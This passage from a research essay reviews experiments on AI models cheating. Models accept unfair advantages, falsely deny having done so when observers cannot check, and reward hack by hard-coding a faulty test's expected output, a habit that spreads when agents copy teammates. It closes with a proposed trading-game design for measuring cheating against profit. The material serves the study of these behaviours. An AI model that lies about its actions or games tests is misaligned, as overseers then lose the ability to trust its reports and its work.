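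Zeng and Rudzicz also varied two factors that matter in the theory: the risk of punishment and the instruction to maximise points and survival. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints dropped from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the private channel. All eight open models accepted or refused exactly as before. Three small models showed little concern for fairness, accepting the channel 62–95% of the time even when the offer raised ethical concerns about it. When the offer also warned of penalties such as disqualification, they accepted 33–51% of the time.

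There were always four players, and the rewards for playing honestly stayed the same. The high uptake shows that many models will accept an unfair advantage even when honest play is still viable.

#### Lying about it afterwards

Zeng and Rudzicz also tested whether newer models would hide what they had done, as GPT-4 did in the insider-trading test. After a model had accepted a tool under neutral wording, they asked it whether it had. In some versions, the model knew that the observer could check the record, while in others the observer would see only the model's statement.

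Claude Opus 5 always told the truth. Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting a tool every time the observer couldn't check, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 denied it in some of those cases. The models almost never denied it when the observer could check. Altogether, the models made false denials in 72 of 456 reports, and in 65 of those 72 the model had chosen to keep the tool.

A 10-point penalty for having accepted the tool didn't consistently make lying more common. For GPT-5.5 and the private channel, false denials fell from 47% to 13%. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting some tools that were fair and open to everyone, so it wasn't only hiding misconduct. Whether anyone could catch the lie seems to have mattered more than the size of the penalty for telling the truth.

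### Copying a teammate

A model may also start cheating because it sees another model do it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave models programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. If the correct answer was 7, the faulty test might require 8. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing, or by stopping to report the problem. It could also cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned 8, which the instructions forbade.

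This is relevant because the agents had no honest way to pass the tests. Yet only 7% of the agents working alone cheated. Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. Among agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Both groups had the same faulty test and the same rule against cheating.

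The effect may be so large because the record both showed the agents how to cheat and suggested that they would get away with it. Vaid separated these explanations by changing only the label on the same cheat. Permission mattered, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was included that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Having a working example also mattered, since in another experiment 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat copied it even though an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat.

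Even a hint that cheating was allowed could prompt agents to cheat. Agents in teams had read a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

#### Cheating in a network of 256

Vaid also built networks in which each of 256 agents could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after cheating began to spread, 30% of agents were cheating if honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if honest agents posted warnings.

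The habit didn't last in these networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. It persisted more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents cheated on a second problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one.

These agents were teammates with no money at stake, so the percentages might be very different among rival traders. But copying could easily be mistaken for a response to thin profits. For example, a profitable kind of manipulation might become visible on a blockchain just as more bots arrive and margins fall. If the other bots' owners copy it, manipulation will spread while honest profits shrink, even if the owners would have copied it regardless of margins.

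Vaid's closest test of failure by itself showed agents the work of six honest teammates whose code had all failed. About 14% of these agents cheated, compared with none of the 155 agents in teams of seven that saw an empty record. Seeing honest teammates fail seems to encourage some cheating, but much less than seeing a cheat succeed.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Other models varied a lot, so a result from gpt-5.6-luna is a poor guide to models in general.

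### The experiment that is still missing

None of these researchers reduced what a model could earn honestly and then measured how its behaviour changed. Lei and colleagues plan a similar experiment, using a version of their shop in which buyers have less money and sellers must compete for them. But falsely advertised products might also go unsold, reducing the gain from cheating as well as the honest profit. Under the franchise-value condition, a seller might then have no more reason to cheat than before.

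A better experiment would add a chance to cheat to the test suggested for Alpha Arena, and keep the gain from cheating fixed. In each round of a trading game, the model could use its capital for one of two trades:

- **A safe trade**, whose profit the researchers control.
- **A directional bet**, which wins $43 or loses $37 with equal probability and so earns $3 on average.

The model could also make a forbidden trade that always adds $10 but has a 2% chance of permanently excluding it. The game would have a 1% chance of ending after each round. These numbers match the earlier franchise-value example, so the model should refuse any forbidden trade that earns less than 1.98 rounds of honest profit.

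The table shows what a model would do if it maximized average profit and had enough capital to survive a run of losing bets.

| Safe profit per round | Largest gain it would refuse | $10 forbidden trade | Directional bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | $31.68 | Refuses | Refuses |
| $8 | $15.84 | Refuses | Refuses |
| $4 | $7.92 | Accepts | Refuses |
| $2 | $5.94 | Accepts | Accepts |
| $1 | $5.94 | Accepts | Accepts |

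(The limit stops falling at $5.94 because the model can earn $3 a round from the bet, however little the safe trade pays.)

Cheating should therefore start before betting does. A model that started both cheating and betting at $8 would be responding to something besides the payoffs, perhaps to the decline itself. The researchers could test this by keeping some runs at $4 throughout. If models cheated after a drop from $16 to $4 but not in the constant $4 runs, the drop would matter as well as the level.

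#### Adding rivals without shrinking the profit

The number of rivals has to vary separately from the safe profit. Each model could play alone, with three rivals or with nine, but always have its own safe trade that nobody else can take. If cheating increased with the number of rivals while the safe profit stayed at $16, rivalry itself would be encouraging it. Reducing the safe profit for a model playing alone would test whether thin profits are enough to increase cheating without rivals.

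At first, the rivals should be simple programs that never cheat, so the model has nobody to copy. Every model should receive the same instructions, without a ranking or a threat to shut down the losers. A few extra runs could combine the $16 profit with a false message about a price war, to measure how much of the effect comes from the message.

Testing five profit levels with three numbers of rivals gives 15 combinations. If falling profits raised the share of runs with any cheating from 10% to 30%, a comparison of two combinations would need about 60 runs in each to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Lei and colleagues used five runs per condition. Running all 15 combinations 60 times would take about 900 runs for each model.

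#### What to measure

The researchers should record each kind of risk separately, since a model might take more of one and less of another:

- **Market risk:** how much the value of the model's positions typically changes in a round.
- **Execution risk:** how often a trade fails or only half completes, and what that costs. The safe trade would need a version with two parts, the second of which sometimes fails.
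- **Leverage:** its average and highest level during a run.
- **Rule risk:** the number of forbidden trades multiplied by the chance of exclusion, with the harm to other traders recorded separately.

Researchers should allow borrowing only in a second set of runs, because a model could use it to restore the profit they had removed. The second set could also let models leave with their winnings, pay for a faster connection or propose a deal to a rival. If models could only act honestly, gamble or cheat, the test would exaggerate how often thin profits lead to gambling and cheating.
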